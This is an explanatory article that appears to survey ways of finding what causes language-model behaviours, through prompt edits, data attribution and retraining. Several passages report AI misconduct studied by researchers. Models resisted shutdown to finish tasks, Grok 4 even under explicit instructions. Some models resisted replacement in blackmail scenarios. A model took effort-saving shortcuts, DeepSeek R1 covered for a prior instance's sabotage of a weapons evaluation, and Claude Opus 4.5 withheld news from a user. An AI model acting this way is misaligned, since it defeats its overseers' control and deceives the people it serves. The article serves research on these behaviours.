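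The model took the shortcut steadily less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which is what should happen if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers presented the situation as someone else's and asked what to do, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have done so. The shortcuts therefore seem to come from a real tendency to avoid work rather than from the scenario itself.

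It is harder to tell whether Kimi knew that the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would look at. Kimi was no more likely to pick a narrow review after taking a shortcut than after fixing everything. But it may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide that it had done so. The researchers accept that these possibilities limit how much they can conclude from this result.

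### Evidence without an answer key

Jia and Wu knew what their models had learned from because they had planted reward tags in the training data. Nobody knows for certain why Kimi took its shortcuts, so the conclusion can't be checked against a known answer. Singh and colleagues instead look for agreement between independent experiments, meaning ones that would go wrong for different reasons. The two rewrites of the maths test are only partly independent. If R1 paid less attention to the threat in both, their results would agree but still be misleading.

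Several experiments are also necessary because redundant causes can hide one another, as in the X-ray studies. In another scenario, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs, and never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with something mundane. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only slightly, to 59%. But the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3% once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons for concern, which showed that the country did matter.

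A more basic objection is that the protocol starts from written reasoning, which may not drive the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker-playing agent that estimated its chances and restated a rule that called for a raise, then didn't raise because its hand had only "marginal strength". Misapplied rules of this kind made up 33.4% of the interpretable errors by Haiku, a small Claude model, but only 8.4% of those by DeepSeek-Reasoner. How reliably a stated rule predicts the action therefore depends on the model.

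A model's account of its motives can also depend on how researchers ask for it. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors in every run where it had warned them, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical concerns from the company's documents lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, more than any other edit the researchers made. When asked to rank its motives rather than justify its changes, the model most often put human rights first.

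The protocol partly addresses the objection, because researchers use the reasoning only to form hypotheses, which they then test with the edits. But if the true cause never appears in the reasoning, they may not think to test it.

Researchers can also test whether the model's reasoning affects its answer. In one scenario, DeepSeek R1 found a note from a "previous instance" of itself, which had secretly made a test too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs, often after writing that it was the same model and should be consistent. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, R1 said no in 7.4% of runs. The researchers then restored the original note but made R1 rewrite any sentence in its reasoning that mentioned the previous instance's identity, and the rate fell from 46.9%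 to 33.0%. Those sentences influenced R1's answer, but removing them produced only about a third of the drop produced by changing the note's author.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known disagreement about a possibly misleading test is over whether models resist being turned off. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down before they could finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could complete the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives interference rates of 88–95% for the three most capable of these, o3, GPT-5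 and Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included Rajamanoharan and Nanda, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its results first. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
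| Instructions say in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions also say that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The second version instructed the model to finish the problems and allow the shutdown, without specifying which took priority. When the model failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

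The third version of the instructions stated which instruction took priority and explained what complying would involve. It produced no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%. The same instructions also produced no failures on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication on o4-mini, found that the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with DeepMind's. With only 100 runs, the true rate under DeepMind's instructions could still be as high as about 3%.

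The last version in the table is the most informative about motives, because it didn't add a stronger order. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake should also have resisted after finishing its work. The DeepMind team concluded that Gemini had been trying to complete what it saw as its main task, and that Palisade's scenario provides little evidence of a survival drive.

Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, with less success. Futurism quoted the group as saying that clearer wording lowered resistance but "often does not eliminate it". In trials by Schlatter and colleagues, some models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which developers use for standing orders, than in the user's message. According to Thorstad, an instruction in the user's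 message reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to allow the shutdown even if that interrupted its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

These results conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most under explicit instructions. Palisade's wording also worked less well than the team's own wording in the DeepMind scenario, so some of the disagreement comes from phrasing. The instruction that finally worked on Grok 4 was similar to the one that worked on Gemini, since both made shutdown the top priority.

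Critics of the DeepMind analysis dispute that ambiguity explains the original result. They cite *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. An agent can't finish its maths problems if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't care about its own existence. On this view, the theory predicts that result. The model's compliance with a clear order to allow shutdown shows that it currently gives such orders more weight than its task, but not that it lacked a reason to resist. Critics add that nobody can write an order against every harmful subgoal in advance.

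Nanda accepts that models may pursue an assigned task in this narrow way, but he thinks this differs greatly from having a goal that persists across situations. He considers the narrow problem fairly tractable if developers can state in plain language which instructions come first and models obey. His critics expect much the same danger if every new task leads a model to the same harmful subgoals. They also expect instructions to become less effective as developers train models on longer tasks.

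The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because it is largely about future models. They are evidence against a strong survival drive in the models DeepMind tested, but not against narrow goal pursuit, because resistance caused by narrow goal pursuit would also disappear when the shutdown comes after the task. Ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for Gemini's behaviour under the second set of instructions. It is a less reasonable one for Grok 4, which resisted 67% of the time even though its instructions covered the case of an unfinished task.

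Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about Palisade's results. The results come from a single task in which resisting did no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained under explicit instructions came from one model out of thirteen. In the blackmail scenarios, some models resisted being replaced without having been given a goal, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task.

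### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Investigations like these take a lot of work, and they leave researchers to judge which explanation is best. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated much of the process and gave explanations a measurable test. Their system is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and came out of a research programme at Anthropic. It works in four steps:

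1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI investigator edit the prompt in 5–15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate AI judge rate how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

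In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function that returns a random whole number. The function took two parameters, "max" and "min", picked a whole number from zero to one less than "max", and added "min". The names were misleading, because with a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2 the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

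A full investigation costs about $1–2, and the system has produced thousands of them. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the system's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A good explanation should help someone predict what a new edit will do. For instance, if the names mislead Gemma, changing them should change its behaviour, but changing the colour of the animation shouldn't.

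To turn this into a test, they write claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the unclear cases in between, which is sensible because a difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims all concern edits the investigator had thought worth trying, so they aren't easy to dismiss. AI judges also remove edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours that shift for no clear reason, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial rewording.

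A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The researchers gave some predictors a tool for reading the target model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, another described the activations in ordinary language, and a third answered questions about them. If a tool explained the behaviour, the predictor's estimates should have been more accurate with it than with the conversation alone.

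None of the three tools helped overall. This held for both target models in the main test and for predictors from three different companies. The predictors did use the tools' output. On the random-number problem, for example, one tool reported that Gemma was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But elsewhere the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains.

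The main reason seems to be that the tools show what information a model is processing, but not what causes what. Their output nearly always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but a reader could already see both in the conversation. For edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions included a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

The same kinds of tools have done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something and asked an investigator to find it. If a model has learned to hide a word, that word may show up in its activations even though it isn't in the prompt. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

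Predicting an edit's effect has no practical use of its own, because anyone who can run the model could try the edit. The test is a substitute for harder cases where no clean edit exists, such as determining whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The tools may work better in those cases. The predictors also could not use methods that alter a model's activations, since those would come close to running the experiment.

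Asking the model itself may not solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and their predictions improved, even on a kind of test not covered in training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so they found no sign that a model has better information about the causes of its behaviour than an outsider with the same evidence. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since reused CHIVE to make training data from about 5,000 edits. The model that describes each edit isn't shown the edit's effect, so the description can't give away the answer.

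These findings affect how to read system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. A developer may report, for example, that a model believed it was allowed to bypass a restriction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it believed otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive when they rest on activation-reading tools, and checking them by experiment where possible.

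The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which testers told Claude Opus 4.5 that it could search the web and that the user wouldn't see the results. They then planted fake results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team amid a scandal. In some runs the model kept this from the user, and Anthropic's system card discusses these cases as deception by omission. A model that hides bad news about its developer would be a serious concern.

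Anthropic investigated and found a less alarming explanation, tracing the apparent deception to Opus's adversarial training. That training had exposed Opus to prompt injections, attacks that hide false or malicious content in material an AI system reads, so that it would learn to ignore them. The planted results were in effect such an attack, and Opus interpreted them as one.

The behaviour could still harm users, who would want to know about a real scandal even if the report looked suspicious. A further edit could test the explanation. If Opus was ignoring a suspected attack, it should be just as likely to leave out an equally suspicious story about another company. If it left out only the stories about Anthropic, its training against attacks couldn't be the whole explanation.

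## Which training data or rewards produced the behaviour?

Anthropic traced Opus 4.5's omissions to its training against prompt injections, which implies that the model would have reported the planted stories if that training had been different. Researchers can check such a claim directly by changing that part of the training and running it again. This is expensive, so they first narrow down where to look.

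Researchers can start by identifying the stage of training at which the behaviour appeared. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it further with preferences or rewards. If a behaviour is absent before a stage and present after it, that stage probably brought it out. In 2026, a team applied Gemini's usual fine-tuning to a Gemini model that had only been pretrained. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, these two stages seem to account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, which the team hadn't expected. The team doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models.

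A single training stage can still involve hundreds of thousands of examples. *Data attribution* methods estimate which of them produced a given behaviour, and researchers usually rank the examples by these estimates.

### Four ways of ranking the examples

An *influence estimate* predicts how the behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

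$$\text{influence of example } m = -\,\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m.$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, for example the probability the model gives to harmful answers, and $\nabla\phi$ is how $\phi$ changes with each of the model's weights. The loss $\ell_m$ is the model's error on example $m$, and training on that example changes the weights to lower it. The formula calculates whether the same change raises $\phi$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction.

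Suppose a model has a single weight, and increasing it raises $\phi$ at a rate of 3 and lowers the example's loss at a rate of 0.2. If $H$ is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−0.2) = 0.15, so the example encourages the behaviour. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, commonly with EK-FAC.

Influence estimates can undercount important words because researchers calculate them at the end of training, when the model may already predict such a word with a probability $p$ close to 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* points out that the usual loss multiplies the word's contribution by $1-p$, so a word predicted with 99% confidence hardly counts, even if it taught the model the fact. Repeated facts are also harder to trace. In tests with invented facts, one influence method found about 90% of the responsible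 documents when a single document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did.

*Activation similarity* ranks training documents by comparing changes in a model's activations. Rosser and Lee, who tested all four kinds of ranking in 2026, gave a model prompts that bring out the behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its activations. They then measured how the model's activations on each training document had changed, and gave the highest ranks to the documents whose change was closest in direction to that average.

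A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations. Rosser and Lee had a larger model write some answers that strongly showed a behaviour and others that strongly avoided it. They trained a probe to tell the two apart, then applied it to every training document. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows mathematically that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of an influence method built around the same concept, which gives a reason to expect this approach to work. The probe methods also ran about 20 times faster.

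The simplest method is to have a *language-model judge* read every document and rate how strongly it would encourage the behaviour. A judge needs no access to the model's internals, but its ratings depend on what it can detect in the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on 8,747 examples that seemed unrelated to Ronald Reagan. The model then named him in 98.4% of its answers to questions about its favourites, up from 9.4%. A keyword search and GPT-4o had flagged nothing in the data, partly because people and language models had already screened it for anything recognisable, but the result still shows that a judge can miss a strong cause.

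### Removing the top examples and retraining

Each of these rankings is a prediction, and even a convincing one can be wrong. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes an experiment with 50 facts that a small language model got right only after fine-tuning. The researchers removed all 11,522 training examples that stated any of these facts and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 percentage points, from about 86%. The model could presumably recover many of the facts from its pretraining or from related examples.

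When they instead removed the 11,522 examples picked by the best influence ranking, accuracy fell by 46 points, although these included only 28% of the examples that stated a typical fact. Part of the larger drop came from general damage, since accuracy on other facts of the same type fell by 14 points, compared with 1 point after the first removal. Still, the ranking would have looked poor if judged by how many fact-stating examples it found.

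So the usual test of a ranking is to remove the top examples, retrain, and measure the behaviour again. Retraining on less data can weaken a behaviour whatever the researchers take out, so they also train a model after removing equally many examples at random, which serves as a placebo control. The useful quantity is

$$\text{effect of the ranking} = \text{rate after random removal} - \text{rate after targeted removal}.$$

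Removing training data at random sometimes has almost no effect. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) examined models that estimate people's age as a marker of health, and measured how far the estimates separated people with type 2 diabetes from a comparison group. The separation was 0.601 standard deviations with all the training data and 0.595 after the researchers removed a random half. In other settings the effect is large, so researchers have to measure it each time.

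Paulo and colleagues applied the test to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

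Removing the most influential fifth of the data reduced the rate of misalignment by only five points, probably because the examples were redundant. A random 5% of them was enough to produce about the full rate, and the removal left sixteen times that amount.

The most influential examples also varied from model to model. When examples were ranked by influence, the rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3–0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A list of influential examples found with one model may therefore be a poor guide to which examples to remove for another.

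### A safety failure traced to preference data

Those experiments used data already known to be bad, but in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri started from a failure that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same family, went through preference training, in which it learned from 378,000 pairs of responses to favour the accepted response over the rejected one. The model refused certain harmful requests before this training but often complied with them afterwards.

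Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the old response from those for the new one, then averaged these differences to get a direction that represented the change. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted response, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. They call the direction a probe, though they computed it from activation differences rather than by training a classifier.

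In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. The way the Allen Institute built the dataset may explain this. A selection of 20 language models answered each prompt, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer became the accepted one. If GPT-4o gave enough credit for doing what the user asked, it would sometimes score compliance higher than refusal. The failure would then be an artifact of the grading, though Xiao and Aranguri didn't test the grader.

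The researchers retrained the model after removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data. On 120 prompts from real conversations that were not used to build the ranking, the rate of harmful responses was 63% lower than after retraining on the full dataset. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random and ranked the data with a gradient-based influence method and with a judge. The gradient and judge methods were less effective than the activation method at this size, but more effective when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

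Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, more than removing the pairs did. But this is weaker evidence about the cause, because swapped pairs teach the model to refuse, which might have reduced the failure even if the original pairs had nothing to do with it. Removal teaches nothing new, so its 63% reduction is a better guide to how much those pairs contributed. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on school-level maths, and both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

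The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that included a response from any of four source models. This probably removed far more data, since about 37% of the pairs would include at least one of the four if the 20 models appeared equally often. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of choosing the models, each of which picked a different set. The 84% came from the most successful of these, and some of its lead over the others may be luck.

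### When removing the data changes little

Rosser and Lee expected similar results for the ordinary habits of an AI assistant. They chose seven behaviours that appeared more often in OLMo 3 after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
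- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Testing four rankings for each of seven behaviours at two removal sizes would take 56 training runs, not counting controls. To make this practical, the researchers used a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data, about 25,000 documents, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The resulting model was only a rough imitation of OLMo 3. It gave usable assistant-like answers 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published model.

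For each behaviour and each ranking of the training documents, researchers removed the top 10% of documents, then the top 25%, and retrained the model each time. For most behaviours, none of the rankings did better than random removal. One behaviour was telling users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 documents ranked highest for this behaviour didn't make it less frequent.

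Bold type was even simpler to test, because anyone can find it without a ranking. Rosser and Lee deleted every pair of asterisks, the code for bold, from the training documents. The share of answers that used bold didn't fall.

When researchers used the probe to choose which training data to remove, the model from one run cited ethical frameworks much less often. But its scores on all the other behaviours were similar to those of the model before fine-tuning, so that training run had probably gone badly. If they had measured only the target behaviour, the removal would have looked successful.

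Refusal was the only behaviour that removing data clearly reduced, and the probe and the judge worked best. Rosser and Lee confirmed this by adding data. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems didn't become more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it did when they added the documents that ranked in the top 25% for refusal. The failure Xiao and Aranguri removed from OLMo 2 also concerned refusal, which is probably not a coincidence. Refusal seems to depend on a fairly small and recognisable part of the data.

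The rankings might have failed elsewhere because the methods didn't work, so Rosser and Lee also ran a positive control, a test with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Then they removed half of the mixture in different ways.

| Documents removed | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers |
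|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| 6,000 at random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Top 6,000 by influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Top 6,000 by activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Top 6,000 by probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Top 6,000 by judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Random removal alone cut misalignment by a quarter, so the other methods need to be compared with it. EK-FAC lowered the rate by 6.6 points, only 1.8 more than random removal did. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, even before counting variation between training runs. The judge clearly did better than random removal. Activation similarity removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples do more harm than others.

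The control shows that three of the four methods can find a responsible set of documents when one exists and stands out. The control was easier than the main experiment because the risky advice made up half of its mixture and looked quite different from the other half, and the researchers removed as many documents as there were risky ones. It did not test whether the methods could find a cause spread thinly over thousands of ordinary documents. The main experiment could also have missed small effects, because with 100 questions per behaviour, the difference between two models' yes-or-no rates has a margin of error of about 14 points when both are near 50%.

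### Behaviours taught and behaviours elicited

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for their results. The fine-tuning data may teach a behaviour so diffusely that no small set of documents is responsible. Alternatively, the model may already have had the behaviour as part of an assistant-like character it picked up earlier, and fine-tuning only elicits that character. In that case, almost any training on assistant-like answers would bring the behaviour out.

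The results from the model trained only on programming problems support the second explanation. All the behaviours except refusal still became more common, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold type and comments about feelings being valid increased less than they did with the full data. A model trained only on reasoning and science problems gave similar results.

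The researchers also looked for the behaviours in the model before fine-tuning. That model often loses track of the question, so it can seem to lack habits it would show if it stayed on task. To correct for this, they started its reasoning with "Okay," and, in a separate check, counted only answers that an assistant could plausibly give. Both changes made its behaviour more like the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. Clear gaps remained for using bold type, refusing, and telling users that their feelings are valid. In a further test, both models continued answers that broke off just before the behaviour. By this measure, fine-tuning had taught only two of the behaviours, refusing and telling users that their feelings are valid.

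The distinction explains much, but not all, of the pattern. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to tell people that their feelings are valid, and removing the documents didn't help. Results for bold type varied between tests.

An earlier training stage may be part of the explanation. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through a stage called mid-training, whose data include an older collection that the developers also used to build part of the fine-tuning data. If the model learned a habit from that collection, removing similar documents from the fine-tuning data would be too late to prevent it. When Rosser and Lee started from a copy that hadn't been through mid-training, removal worked somewhat better, especially for valid feelings, but they still found the effect surprisingly small.

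Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports that replacing answers in the training data can prevent a behaviour when removing them doesn't. Its example is Gemini's habit of doubting that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year. The team trained a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The model learned the habit when the answers came from another Gemini model, but not when they were the ones OLMo had trained on, which came from other companies' models.

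The team then focused on 734 prompts where one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers on these prompts alone was enough to produce the habit. Using the other answers on these prompts and Gemini's on the rest prevented it. But dropping the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect.

This makes sense if the remaining answers contain the habit in a milder form, or imply the kind of assistant that would have it. Without examples about dates, the model's handling of them depends on what it learns from the rest of the data, whereas replacement answers train it to handle them differently. The team couldn't tell which mechanism was responsible. They did find evidence against *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes through unrelated data between models that share a starting point, because the two Gemini models had different starting points.

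A removal test therefore works best for a behaviour that depends on a small number of examples. If any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour, the test has the same problem of redundant causes as the X-ray studies. The fine-tuning data may still be responsible even when a targeted removal has no more effect than a random one.

Researchers can also find the examples responsible for a behaviour and still fail to correct it fully. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) analyses about 260,000 preference pairs used to train later OLMo models. The researchers used a model's representations of these pairs to predict how much preference training would strengthen or weaken various behaviours. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned. One group of pairs taught models to offer more web links on sensitive topics, and almost all of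 these links were invented. Another group taught models to praise users for nonsense about physics. The researchers' interventions only partly reduced either behaviour. Goodfire sells software based on these methods, which makes its report of these limited results more credible.

### OpenAI's goblins

In reinforcement learning, an odd habit may come from the reward rather than from any document. OpenAI's April 2026 post *Where the goblins came from* describes such a case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors where a creature was out of place. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated the cause.

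The first clue was where the goblins appeared. Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher by a factor of

$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI points out that if the word had become fashionable across the internet, its use would have spread more evenly. A ratio of 78 makes that explanation very unlikely, but the ratio is consistent with at least three others: the Nerdy instructions could prompt such language by themselves, people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, or training may have rewarded the word in Nerdy answers.

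To examine the rewards, OpenAI compared answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. Because the compared answers were to the same task, differences in what users talk about can't explain this result. The result also shows that the model had an incentive to use the words.

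The 76.2% figure doesn't measure how large the difference was, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If the reward were equally likely to go either way on each dataset, and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more.

The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which often mentioned goblins, rather than goblins themselves. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but the post doesn't mention such a test. The distinction may not matter much for explaining where the habit came from, since either kind of reward would have encouraged goblins.

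Neither clue explained why goblins also appeared in ordinary answers, since OpenAI had applied this reward only to Nerdy ones. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins in both kinds of answer during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, which weakens the idea that the instructions alone were responsible. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

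That is plausible. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' agent, which learned from a meaningless tag to run needless web searches, shows that training can affect tasks other than the ones that prompted it. But two rates that rise together may also share a cause. Another reward or dataset in the same training run could have encouraged whimsical metaphors everywhere and produced much the same proportions.

Later models add a little more evidence. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. This was expected whatever the habit's origin, because two thirds of the mentions had come from Nerdy answers. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did after the withdrawal, so by then the habit clearly didn't depend on the Nerdy instructions.

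OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop kept the goblin habit going. In its account, the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, the company reused some of those answers as fine-tuning data, and the next model learned the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples show that the loop could have operated, but Rosser and Lee's experience with bold type is a reason not to assume that the model needed them to learn the habit.

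The post doesn't report a training run that isolates the reward's effect. OpenAI could train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the original Nerdy reward and one with a version that gives no advantage to creature words. It could then compare how often each copy mentions goblins in ordinary answers, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. If both copies developed the habit, the reward would not be its main cause. The cost of these runs may not have seemed worthwhile for a harmless quirk in a very large model.

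Goodfire's researchers ran the closest thing to such an experiment when they deliberately put goblins into preference data. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about 50% of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. Their method identified the goblin data, and their interventions removed the habit. So researchers can undo a habit learned from preference data when its source is concentrated enough. OpenAI's case involved a different kind of training and perhaps a much more spread-out source.

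For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about such creatures. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing what the model learned, and users can switch it off. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, if a later model didn't mention goblins, researchers couldn't tell whether the reward, the reused answers or both had sustained the habit.

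## Does an apparent bias hold beyond the dataset that showed it?

OpenAI found the goblin habit in ChatGPT's answers to users, so it was known to exist outside a test. But researchers know most alleged biases only from datasets built to measure them. Looking for the bias in a second dataset helps only if a different process produced that dataset. A second benchmark generated with the same prompt will probably contain the same artifacts and seem to confirm the result, as would new SNLI pairs from the same crowdworkers.

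Some artifacts remain even in data produced by a different process. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared the words associated with hate speech on four platforms: Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. On Twitter, the third strongest sign of a hateful post was "RT", which marks a repost. It wasn't in the top ten on any other platform or in the average across platforms. But "jews" and "black" stayed near the top of the average. Ramponi and Tonelli still class these words as spurious, because naming a group isn't hateful. A classifier trained on such data flagged "what have jews done to you?" as hate speech. The words may rank highly across platforms simply because hateful posts mention the same groups. A cue that disappears on new data was probably an artifact of the old dataset, but one that remains may still be spurious.

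### A benchmark and a model built from the same prompt

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a shared process can inflate a score on MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark that tests whether search models can find another statement of the same maths problem. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each problem under one fixed prompt and added three near-misses, small edits that turn it into a different problem. A search model ranks 117,088 documents by their similarity to a query, and its score is the percentage of 15,000 queries for which the right document comes first. The easy, medium and hard tiers differ in how heavily the rewrite disguises the original.

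Habibullah and colleagues call this procedure the benchmark's recipe, and training on data made the same way *recipe-matching*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model on 6,145 rows each, using the same source problems and settings. For the "recipe" model, a different company's language model wrote the training pairs under the benchmark's published prompt. For the "verified" model, a computer algebra system made small symbolic changes to each problem, proved the results equivalent, and found a counterexample for every near-miss. A third, "other-prompt" model served as a control, trained on the near-misses from the verified model's data and on rewrites that a language model had produced under an unrelated prompt.

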